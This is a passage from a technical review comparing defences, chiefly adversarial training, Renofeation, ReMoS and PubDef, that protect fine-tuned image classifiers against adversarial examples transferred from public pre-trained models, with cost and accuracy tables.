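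Zhao and Bagchi's timings allow a more exact estimate for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the weights of a Swin-B, a widely used vision transformer, for 40 passes through Caltech256, a set of photographs in about 256 categories, on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. One-step training took 231 minutes and seven-step training took 810, so each extra step added about 96 minutes. Subtracting one step from the one-step time gives 135 minutes, almost exactly the 136 that ordinary fine-tuning took. Since the times fit a straight line so well, we can also estimate the step counts that Zhao and Bagchi did not run:

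| PGD steps | Forward-and-back passes per update | Hours on one A100 | Compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 4 | 7.1 (estimate) | 3.1 times |
| 7 | 8 | 13.5 | 6.0 times |
| 10 | 11 | 18.3 (estimate) | 8.1 times |

The measured slowdowns are below K + 1 because a PGD step took only about 70% as long as an ordinary update. Jeddi and colleagues give a slowdown of 8 to 10 times for standard PGD training, which is consistent with about ten steps.

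Adversarial training is slow even when the backbone is frozen. In the same experiment, ordinary training of a linear classifier took 0.71 hours, while seven-step adversarial training took 11.98 hours, nearly 17 times as long. The frozen weights need no updates, but every attack step still requires a gradient through the whole backbone to the pixels. By the same estimate, three steps would take about 5.5 hours.

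Most companies can afford a few extra hours on one graphics card, so compute is a weaker objection to adversarial training in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Shafahi and colleagues report that one robust ImageNet model took 128 graphics cards to train from scratch, though it used 30 steps rather than three.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for CIFAR-10 and forty for handwritten digits, and Shafahi and colleagues used two for ImageNet. Chin and colleagues used three when they applied adversarial training to DELTA, the fine-tuning method that keeps a model's features close to the public model's. They also doubled the training iterations, so training took about eight times as many passes as ordinary DELTA. They give no reason for choosing three, but three steps take half as much computation as seven and avoid relying on a single step, which can fail badly.

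### Why a single step can fail

One-step adversarial training is the cheapest version, and it sometimes works almost as well as PGD. At other times it leaves the network with no robustness at all. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, then attacked it with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
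| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 8/255 from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust early in training, then loses all of that robustness within a single pass through the data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under a one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who checked only the one-step figure would have concluded that the network had become more robust.

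The one-step attack finds the worst alteration only if the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the network right everywhere within the budget. It can bend the loss so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless spot, while other spots nearby still fool the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The two gradients stopped pointing in similar directions at the moment of collapse.

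Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied alterations to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by limiting the variety in ten-step PGD training, making every pixel's final change exactly plus or minus the budget. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety can't be essential. They concluded that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average alteration smaller, and the straight-line assumption is more accurate over shorter distances. Single steps of 7/255 with no randomness worked about as well as the random start.

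A random start also only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a collapse after about 15,000 batches, and found that a few batches of PGD training at that point let the network recover. Chin and colleagues fine-tune for 30,000 batches, and twice that with adversarial training, so a collapse would have had plenty of time to happen if they had used one step. (Their networks started from pre-trained weights, which may make a difference.)

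Three-step PGD computes its second and third gradients at the points the earlier steps reached, so a misleading gradient at the starting point isn't enough to defeat the attack. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* describes two-step training as one-step training from an adversarial starting point instead of a random one, and attributes the better adversarial examples to that starting point. The same reasoning favours three steps, but it doesn't prove that three are always enough.

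Other methods stabilise single-step training. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, penalises the network when the gradients at a picture and at a nearby point point in different directions. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several other fixes, but argues that they don't adequately explain how the collapse happens.

### Reusing gradients

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, saves time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the alteration to the image. Ordinary training already runs a backward pass to get the gradient for the weights, and continuing that pass to the pixels gives the gradient for the attack with almost no extra computation.

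This allows only one attack step per weight update. To attack each picture several times, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, carrying the alteration forward, and makes m times fewer passes through the data. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% under a 20-step attack in 785 minutes. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.84% but took 5,418 minutes.

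Most of that advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues sped up both methods with techniques such as a learning rate that rises and then falls. Free training then reached 45% accuracy under attack in 17.4 minutes and seven-step PGD in 17.5, because PGD needed 10 passes through the data instead of 80. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets.

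On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, two-step PGD training beat free training by about four points on clean pictures and between four and five under attack, but took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues used steps of 2/255 there, so two steps were just enough to reach the edge of the budget. A developer who has enough compute for a few PGD steps may therefore get a better model than one who uses the free method.

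### Does the number of steps matter in fine-tuning?

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained from random weights. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) compared one-step and seven-step training on pre-trained models, so their study is more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes. They used two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, and five datasets. They tested full fine-tuning, training a linear classifier, updating only the bias terms, and adding small adapter modules. Their one-step attack had no random start or other stabiliser.

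The table gives their results for full fine-tuning of Swin-B with a budget of 8/255. The attack used ten PGD steps:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, seven-step training | Clean accuracy, one-step training | Accuracy under attack, seven-step training | Accuracy under attack, one-step training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech256 | 76.33% | 77.87% | 50.24% | 50.13% |
| Dogs | 65.28% | 66.75% | 24.48% | 23.82% |
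| Flowers | 80.06% | 80.87% | 48.43% | 47.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.51% | 92.38% | 60.08% | 57.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.35% | 72.39% | 36.17% | 35.74% |

Averaged over all the datasets and fine-tuning methods for Swin-B, one-step training scored 1.39 points lower than three-step training under attack and 1.21 points higher on clean pictures, and it took a quarter of the time. At 4/255, the gap under attack was only 0.39 points. The gaps were similar under AutoAttack, at half a point or less on dogs and flowers, so the one-step models weren't resisting only weak attacks.

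One-step training did break down at larger budgets. With full fine-tuning, catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255, and at 16/255 the one-step model's best accuracy under attack was ten percentage points below the seven-step model's. The linear classifier showed no catastrophic overfitting, even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that updating fewer weights limits how curved training can make the loss surface. But the linear classifier's accuracy under attack at 32/255 was still only 5.01% with one step and 10.88% with seven.

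They did not test three steps, but the results would probably fall between those for one step and seven, which differ little at ordinary budgets. If so, a developer would gain little by going from three steps to seven, and the main reason to prefer three steps over one would be to guard against collapse.

This reassuring result depends on the starting point, since both transformers had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. Most public models haven't, including the ImageNet models that Chin and colleagues fine-tuned. A network that starts out robust may already have the nearly linear loss that makes a single step accurate, whereas an ordinary model would have to acquire it during fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi also report each model at its most robust point in training. A developer can do the same by stopping early, but only if they keep testing with PGD during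 training.

Jeddi and colleagues start from an ordinarily trained model and make it robust with brief adversarial fine-tuning, during which the learning rate rises slowly and then falls fast. They claim better accuracy and robustness than standard PGD training with about a tenth of the computation. This suggests that the starting model doesn't have to be robust, but their experiments keep the model on its original task. A developer who adapts a public model has to teach it a new task while making it robust.

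If the public model is robust, the attacker can download it too. This could help them, because an attack has to work on robust features to succeed on a robust surrogate. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, the network with seven-step training kept 86.0% accuracy against attacks computed on an ordinary network, but 64.2% against attacks computed on one that also had seven-step training. A developer who switches to a robust public model should therefore test against attacks computed on that model, since attacks from an ordinary one would make the defence look better than it is.

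Even so, a robust backbone could greatly help developers who freeze it. Chin and colleagues' attack almost completely broke a linear dog-breed classifier, though with a very large budget. Zhao and Bagchi's robust dog-breed classifier also had a frozen backbone, and it kept 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. AutoAttack had full access to that classifier, so an attacker with only the backbone and the same budget would be unlikely to do better.

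### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on unaltered pictures. These losses come from networks trained from random weights:

| Network and data | PGD steps | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues, narrow ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 |
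| Shafahi and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 78.84% | 67.94% | 10.9 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 78.84% | 59.87% | 19.0 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2 | 76.04% | 64.13% | 11.9 |

The wide ResNet, whose layers are ten times as wide as the narrow one's, lost much less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary that keeps every altered picture on the right side must be more complicated than one that separates only the clean pictures, so a network must be larger to learn it. This is a disadvantage for developers who use small models such as ResNet-18.

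On CIFAR-100, training with seven steps instead of two lowered clean accuracy by another eight points and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack by less than six, from 17.08% to 22.76%. Results with three steps would presumably be closer to those with two. A developer who expects attacks to be rare might reasonably prefer fewer steps for the higher clean accuracy, even if they saved no time.

The training budget also has a large effect on clean accuracy. With seven steps and full fine-tuning on Caltech256, Zhao and Bagchi's Swin-B had 82.95% clean accuracy at a budget of 2/255, 76.33% at 8/255 and 66.38% at 16/255. They give no figure for ordinary fine-tuning, so the total drop is unknown, but training against larger alterations clearly lowers accuracy on normal pictures. A defence that only has to resist attacks computed on one known public model might avoid much of that drop.

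## How did three-step adversarial training fare against a defence built for this attacker?

Chin and colleagues designed Renofeation for a developer who expects attacks built from one known public model. It starts the new network from random weights instead of the public model's (reinitialisation), then trains it to imitate the public model's features while random disturbances prevent exact imitation (noisy feature distillation).

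### How Renofeation works

Chin and colleagues' earlier results suggested the design. Networks with random starting weights resisted the attack but were less accurate, while DELTA, which keeps a model's features close to the public model's, was accurate but easy to attack. Renofeation takes the feature matching from DELTA and the starting point from the random networks:

1. Build a network with random starting weights.
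2. Run a batch of the developer's own pictures through both the public model and the new network.
3. While doing so, set some randomly chosen channels of the new network to zero. This is spatial dropout.
4. Update the new network to lower its classification loss and bring its features closer to the public model's. The public model stays fixed.
5. Save the weights at intervals late in training and use their average as the final model. This is stochastic weight averaging.

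In outline, step 4 lowers

L(θ, x, y) + λ Σₗ ‖fₗ(x, θ) − fₗ(x, θ₀)‖²

where θ is the new network's weights, θ₀ is the public model's and fₗ is the output of layer l. The number λ sets how much the feature matching counts. DELTA has a similar objective but starts with θ equal to θ₀.

The starting point matters because the developer's photographs show only how the public model responds to photographs. In an invented example, suppose one of the model's features is 0.9p₁ − 0.4p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels that are equally bright in every training picture. On those pictures, the feature is always half the brightness of either pixel, so any two weights that add up to 0.5 match it perfectly.

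When the pixels are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Training can therefore correct the sum of the weights, but the difference between them stays as it was at the start. A network that starts from the public weights already matches and doesn't change. One that starts from random weights of 0.3 and 0.6 ends at 0.1 and 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 8 then raises the public feature as far as possible by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second:

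| Network | Final weights | Feature when both pixels are 100 | Change under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | 0.9, −0.4 | 50 | +10.4 |
| Started from the public weights | 0.9, −0.4 | 50 | +10.4 |
| Started from random weights | 0.1, 0.4 | 50 | −2.4 |

All three networks agree on every training picture, but the attack moves the last one's feature the wrong way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) explain the weakness of fine-tuning in much the same way in *ReMoS*, a study of the flaws that models inherit from public ones. The developer's dataset is small and has little to do with the boundaries that an attack exploits, so fine-tuning mostly leaves those boundaries in place. When the researchers compared weights before and after fine-tuning, most had hardly changed.

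Real photographs vary much more than the two-pixel example, so a new network trained to match the public model's features on them also learns some of that model's responses to altered pictures. That may be why a network trained with DELTA from random weights was still easier to attack than networks that had learned nothing from the public model.

Spatial dropout should make the copy less exact. A network like ResNet-18 arranges its features in channels, each a small map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. Ordinary dropout zeroes single values, which often resemble their neighbours on the map, so it removes little information. Spatial dropout removes more because it zeroes whole channels. The public model's features stay complete, so the new network can't match them exactly on every batch and has to spread information across more channels.

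Weight averaging smooths out changes that suited only the most recent batches, which often improves accuracy on new pictures. It should also stop the network from fitting the public features too closely on the training pictures. But this argument is weaker than the one for dropout, because if each saved network missed the public features by its own random errors, averaging could cancel some of those errors and bring the final network closer to the public model.

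### How much each part helped

The results on dogs and actions separate the effect of the random start from the combined effect of dropout and averaging. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the accuracy under attack:

| Training | Dogs, ASR | Dogs, accuracy under attack | Actions, ASR | Actions, accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DELTA from public weights | 95.65% | 3.7% | 93.51% | 5.0% |
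| DELTA from random weights | 37.93% | 51% to 52% | 60.83% | About 30% |
| Renofeation | 9.83% | 70.4% | 7.16% | 73.4% |
| Random weights, no feature matching | 5.99% | 66.5% | 5.82% | 48.9% |

(The second row is approximate. It uses the fact that clean accuracy was less than two points below that of DELTA from public weights.)

On dogs, the random start lowered the ASR by 58 percentage points, and dropout and averaging lowered it by another 28. On actions, the random start lowered it by 33 points, and dropout and averaging by another 54. On birds, the random start alone lowered the ASR to 7.28%, just above the 6.14% for a network with no feature matching, so dropout and averaging could lower it little further.

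Renofeation's effect on clean accuracy also depended on the task. Chin and colleagues describe its clean accuracy as competitive with fine-tuning. On actions it was 79.07%, more than a point above both ordinary fine-tuning and DELTA. On dogs it was 78.11%, nearly four points below fine-tuning and more than six below DELTA. Most of the loss on dogs came from dropout and averaging, since the random start accounted for less than two points. The public features suit the dog pictures unusually well, so copying them imprecisely probably loses more useful information there than on other tasks.

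The last row of the table, a network that ignored the public model altogether, shows how much the distillation helps. On dogs, Renofeation was only about four points more accurate than this network under attack, though it was seven points more accurate on clean pictures. On actions, it was more than 24 points more accurate on both. Renofeation is therefore most useful when the developer's own pictures aren't enough to train a good classifier.

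### The comparison with adversarial training

Chin and colleagues added PGD-3 adversarial training to DELTA, starting from the public weights, and trained for twice as many iterations. They also tested a version with the spatial dropout and weight averaging from Renofeation. They ran the comparison on all five of their datasets, with the single-feature attack. These are the results for dogs:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
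| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DELTA | 84.39% | 95.65% | 3.7% |
| DELTA with PGD-3 adversarial training | 82.83% | 85.86% | 11.7% |
| The same, with dropout and weight averaging | 81.42% | 53.03% | 38.2% |
| Renofeation | 78.11% | 9.83% | 70.4% |

Out of 10,000 attacked dog pictures, DELTA would label about 370 correctly, adversarial training about 1,170, and Renofeation about 7,040. The adversarial examples lowered the ASR by about ten points, and adding dropout and averaging lowered it by another 33. So even in the third row, most of the improvement came from parts of Renofeation.

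Adversarial training did worse on some of the other datasets than the table suggests. On actions, indoor scenes and flowers, DELTA with PGD-3 training had a higher ASR than ordinary fine-tuning. For those tasks, dropping DELTA's feature penalty and using ordinary fine-tuning would have protected better against this attack than keeping the penalty and spending extra compute on adversarial training.

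Whether Renofeation's lower clean accuracy on dogs is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all submitted pictures are attacks, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

By this measure, plain DELTA is the most accurate of the four when fewer than about 7.9% of pictures are attacks, and Renofeation is the most accurate above about 9.3%. Between those rates, PGD-3 training with dropout and averaging is slightly more accurate than the others. PGD-3 training alone is never the most accurate. On actions, Renofeation beats DELTA at any rate of attack because it is more accurate on clean pictures too.

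This calculation weights all mistakes equally. For a face check that protects a bank account, letting in one attacker may be far worse than turning away several customers, so a developer might choose Renofeation even if attacks were very rare.

### Why did adversarial training do so badly?

Chin and colleagues' explanation is that Renofeation is designed for attacks that come from the pre-trained model, and adversarial training is not. PGD-3 training computes its alterations on the developer's current model, so that model learns to resist many alterations that this attacker, who never sees it, would not make.

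This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it, because Renofeation and PGD-3 training differ in their starting weights as well as in their assumptions about the attacker. The experiment didn't include adversarial training from random starting weights, which might have been at least as robust as Renofeation.

A developer could also use the same knowledge in adversarial training. They could compute the attack on the public model and train on the altered pictures, with their correct labels, instead of recomputing alterations against the current model. Because the public model never changes, they would need to make the pictures only once. If this worked as well as Renofeation, it would support the explanation that knowledge of the source is what matters. However, this method might leave the developer open to a different attack from the same public model, since the network would have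 been trained against only one.

DELTA was also an awkward base for the test, because its penalty pulls the developer's features towards those of the public model the attacker is using. If the developer also computes the penalty on altered pictures, and uses the public model's response to each altered picture as the target, training directly rewards the weakness it is meant to remove. Using the public model's response to the clean picture as the target would avoid this, because the network would then learn to respond to the altered picture as the public model responds to the original. Adding PGD-3 training to ordinary fine-tuning would have avoided the conflict completely.

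### The attack's budget

The attack's budget of 0.4, or 102/255, is far above the usual 8/255. Chin and colleagues give neither the budget nor the step size for PGD-3 training, so we can only work out what different values would imply.

Three steps from an unaltered picture can cover a budget of 0.4 only if each step is at least 0.133, or 34 brightness levels. Each step must be at least 0.267 to reach either limit from any random starting point. With the common step size of 2/255, three steps cover less than 0.024, about 6% of the attack's budget.

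PGD-3 training lowered DELTA's clean accuracy on dogs by only 1.56 points, which suggests that the training budget was well below 0.4 (102/255). In Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, clean accuracy fell much more than that at budgets far below 0.4. Doubling the number of iterations may have offset some of the loss, and mixing clean pictures into the training would too, but neither is likely to hide the effect of training at 0.4.

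If the training budget was small, the attack went far outside the range that adversarial training is meant to cover, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence works inside that range. A developer who wants protection against faint alterations can't conclude from an ASR of 85.86% at 102/255 that the defence would fail at 8/255.

A large budget also favours Renofeation for a reason that the linear example from the white-box comparison makes clear. Write G for the sum of the absolute effects of all the pixels on a score, ε for the budget, and ρ for the share of the white-box effect that an attacker gets by following the public model. Then

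white-box effect = ε × G

effect of an attack from the public model = ε × ρ × G

Adversarial training mainly lowers G, by making the network less sensitive to every alteration. Renofeation aims to lower ρ, by making the directions that work on the public model irrelevant to the new network. Suppose the attacker has to move a score by more than 6 to change the label (the values of G and ρ are invented):

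| Model | G | ρ | Public-model attack, budget 8 | Public-model attack, budget 102 | White-box attack, budget 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0.9 | 10.8, fooled | 137.7, fooled | 12.0, fooled |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.0, holds | 64.3, fooled | 5.6, holds |
| Different directions | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.4, holds | 4.6, holds | 12.0, fooled |

Both defences stop the attack from the public model at a budget of 8. At 102, only the model with different directions withstands it, because halving sensitivity does not offset a budget nearly 13 times as large. Under the white-box attack, the model with halved sensitivity does better. Chin and colleagues' test corresponds to the fifth column, so a different ranking in the other columns would not contradict their result.

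The attack had a low success rate against their networks with random starting weights, even with an enormous budget, which suggests that ρ can be very small in practice.

With a smaller budget, the attack would probably overturn fewer answers for every defence, and the gap could narrow a lot. Renofeation's accuracy under attack on dogs can't exceed its clean accuracy of 78.11%. DELTA with PGD-3 training has a clean accuracy of 82.83%, so it would match Renofeation's current 70.4% under attack if its ASR fell to 15%. If Renofeation's ASR fell to zero, PGD-3 training would need an ASR of 5.7% to match it. It is unknown whether its ASR would fall that low at 8/255.

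### The training recipe and the missing tests

Three PGD steps on a small network with at most 100 training pictures per class is a weak form of adversarial training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) points out that how well adversarial training works depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. The PGD-3 results therefore don't show how well the method works in general.

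The top entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. Its training used a very large network and an extra 300 million synthetic images. The 73.71% is not directly comparable to Renofeation's 70.4% on dogs, because AutoAttack has full access to its target and a budget of 8/255, while the attack on Renofeation had a much larger budget and no access to the target.

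Few developers with a small dataset could copy the RobustBench entry, so it was reasonable to test a recipe that needs less computation. That recipe, DELTA with PGD-3 training, still needed more computation than Renofeation. It took 60,000 updates with four forward-and-backward passes each, or 240,000 passes in total. Renofeation needs one such pass per update, so at the 90,000 updates that Chin and colleagues gave networks with random starting weights, it needs 90,000 passes, a little over a third as many. Both methods also need a forward pass through the public model to get the features to match. More computation therefore doesn't explain Renofeation's advantage, although Renofeation did get 50% more weight updates.

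Chin and colleagues report no white-box test of Renofeation, so its strength against an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights is unknown. There is no particular reason to expect it to be strong, because its training loop doesn't include a search for harmful alterations, and the random networks it resembles have no special protection against white-box attacks. Like Mądry and colleagues' one-step network, it could do well against one surrogate and still fail completely under a white-box attack.

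They report no adaptive test either. An attacker who knows about Renofeation might look for alterations that survive feature imitation, for example by distilling their own surrogate from the public model. The single-feature attack does not do this.

### An independent run with less training

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Renofeation while evaluating their own defence, ReMoS. They used the same five datasets, both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and an attack based on Rezaei and Liu's. They agree that starting from random weights and then extracting knowledge from the public model works against inherited weaknesses, but their results on clean accuracy were much less favourable.

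Renofeation and DELTA from random weights were both more accurate than networks trained without the public model, but less accurate than fine-tuned ones. Both also did worse on ResNet-50 than on the smaller ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complex network is harder to train on a small dataset. If so, starting from random weights may reduce accuracy more in larger models.

Too little training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 30,000 iterations, a third of what Chin and colleagues used for networks with random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues' networks trained from scratch averaged only 58% of the accuracy of fine-tuned ones, while Chin and colleagues' ResNet-18 results work out at about 83% on the same datasets. If 30,000 iterations were too few to train a network from scratch, they were probably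 too few for Renofeation as well.

Still, equal training time is a fair condition for a developer with a fixed amount of computing. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, fine-tuning reached its best accuracy within 50 minutes on indoor scenes and within 100 minutes on birds, while training from scratch took considerably longer. A developer who chooses Renofeation gives up much of the speed that makes a public model attractive.

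Zhang and colleagues also describe Renofeation as limited to convolutional networks, such as ResNets. They left it out of their experiments on the language models BERT and RoBERTa because methods not designed for such models couldn't reach reasonable accuracy. Matching features from a random start isn't specific to images, but a developer's small dataset is a poor substitute for the huge amount of text used to pre-train a public language model.

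They call adversarial training difficult and ineffective for developers with little data, but they didn't test it, so their study can't show how it compares with the methods they did test.

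## Do later defences, and attackers who adapt, change the result?

Defences other than Renofeation also use knowledge of the attacker's source model. Some researchers have retrained a model to make it less like the public one, or trained it on attacks computed on public models. Others have instead changed adversarial training so that it does less damage to pre-trained features. A few of these studies also consider attackers who know about the defence, send queries or obtain the weights.

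### Moving a model away from the public one

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2018, two years before Renofeation. Their attack works by matching the public model's features, so the defence retrains the developer's model until its features differ from the public model's.

The developer starts with a model whose early layers are copies of the public ones, unfreezes every layer and trains again on the same pictures:

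minimise the classification loss, subject to Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (T(x) − T′(x)) ‖₂ > D

T(x) and T′(x) are the outputs of layer K in the public model and the developer's model, respectively, and the sum is over the training pictures. |W| lists the total size of each neuron's outgoing weights, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so a difference counts more in neurons that later layers rely on. The developer raises the threshold D as long as accuracy stays acceptable.

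| Task | Clean accuracy | Targeted attack success | Untargeted attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, before retraining | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, after retraining | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, before retraining | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, after retraining | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

The defence often stops an attacker trying to impersonate a particular person, but it barely hinders one who will accept any wrong answer. Retraining the face classifier with the defence took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training.

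An attack can still work on a model whose features are far from the public model's. If retraining doubled both features in the wren and gull example, the wren's features would go from (8, 1) to (16, 2), and the features of the gull that imitates it would go from (7, 2) to (14, 4). Both sets of features would be far from their old positions, but the last layer would still label both pictures "wren". The fall in targeted success shows that the real retraining did more than rescale the features, but a developer can't measure protection by distance alone.

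ReMoS, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, discards part of the public model. The idea comes from program slicing, in which a programmer keeps only the lines of code that affect a chosen result. ReMoS does something similar with weights:

1. Run the developer's pictures through the public model, record how often each neuron is active, and work out from this how much each weight matters to the new task.
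2. Combine that measure with the size of the weight to give each weight a score.
3. Keep the relevant weights and reset the others.
4. Fine-tune the resulting network on the developer's data.

Zhang and colleagues' method is a compromise between fine-tuning, which starts from all the public weights, and Renofeation, which starts from none of them. They report that it reduced inherited flaws by 63% to 86% in image models and by 40% to 61% in language models, and lowered accuracy by 3% on average. These ranges include backdoors, which are faults that somebody planted in the public model. For adversarial examples alone, the reduction was 63% to 78% in image models and 40% in language models.

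Many attacks can still succeed after a large reduction. With ordinary transfer learning, the two attacks on image models had inheritance rates of 58.01% and 52.58%. The reported reductions would lower those rates to roughly 12% to 22%. The rates for the two attacks on language models were 64.86% and 94.73%, so a 40% reduction would lower them to about 39% and 57%.

ReMoS may also leave models open to Ban and Dong's attack, which works by raising activations in the first layer. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the weights ReMoS discards are in the later layers, so it would keep more of the public weights in the first layer. The two image attacks they tested work differently, one through the penultimate layer and one through patterns of neuron activity, so their results may not apply to Ban and Dong's attack.

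### Training on attacks from public models

A developer can also attack the public models and train on the resulting adversarial examples. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach into a defence of the same name.

Their attacker can download every public model trained for the same task as the target, but doesn't know the target's weights or training set. The attacker can submit altered pictures but can't use repeated queries to improve them, and can't train or fine-tune a model.

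Unlike the attacker in Chin and colleagues' experiments, PubDef's attacker can use the public models' classification loss, because those models and the target share the same classes. But PubDef's threat model doesn't assume that the target started from one of the public models, and that shared starting point is the main advantage of an attacker who has only the pre-trained model.

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender picks a model to deploy. They began with four public models and PGD. If the defender trains four networks, one against each source, and chooses among them at random, the best play on both sides gives 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four sources did much better, with 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy against the four attacks. Its training loss is

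L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

where f is the developer's network, xᵢ is the picture as altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. In most cases, choosing one attack at random for each update worked as well as anything more elaborate.

Making the altered pictures only once saves time. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data with PubDef take about as long as 26 passes of ordinary adversarial training. Making the pictures accounts for 16 of those 26, and the developer can reuse the pictures for another model.

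The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues got good results with one model from each of four groups:

- models with ordinary training
- models with adversarial training that limits the change to any one pixel
- models with adversarial training that limits the overall size of the change (the L2 norm)
- models trained to cope with image corruption.

The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments left out the L2 group because such models were hard to find. On CIFAR-10, omitting the L2 model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5%, and omitting the corruption model lowered it by 31.7%. Training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about 1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1%.

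They tested PubDef with 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models, or 264 attacks in all, and reported accuracy under whichever attack worked best:

| Data | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 0.0% |
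| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

(The abstract rounds the ImageNet results differently, giving 62% for PubDef against 36% for adversarial training, with clean accuracy 2 points below that of an undefended model.)

This is a much stronger test of adversarial training than testing Chin and colleagues' PGD-3 recipe. The adversarially trained models were the best on RobustBench with the same architecture as PubDef, yet PubDef beat them by 18 to 27 points under attack and was also more accurate on clean pictures. However, PubDef's loss in clean accuracy isn't always negligible. It was 5.3 points on CIFAR-100.

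The pool of attacks may have been especially hard on the adversarially trained models. Half of the 24 public models had robust training, and Mądry and colleagues had found that attacks made with a robust surrogate do more damage to a robust target than attacks made with an ordinary surrogate. But a real attacker could download the robust models too.

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks it had trained on and 63.0% against the strongest of the others. On the two CIFAR sets, the gap was less than two percentage points.

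Training on attacks from the developer's own base model is closer to the fine-tuning problem. Zheng and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning three public vision transformers on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by either their own DTA attack or Ban and Dong's PAP. The alterations were up to 4/255 in training and 10/255 in testing.

| Pre-training method | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DTA | Accuracy under PAP |
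| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5% | 87.75% | 90.52% |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.69% | 26.25% | 97.89% |
| MAE | DTA | 96.44% | 94.52% | 93.82% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.45% | 96.25% | 97.1% |
| DINO | DTA | 89.08% | 88.13% | 89.72% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.28% | 24.35% | 98.36% |

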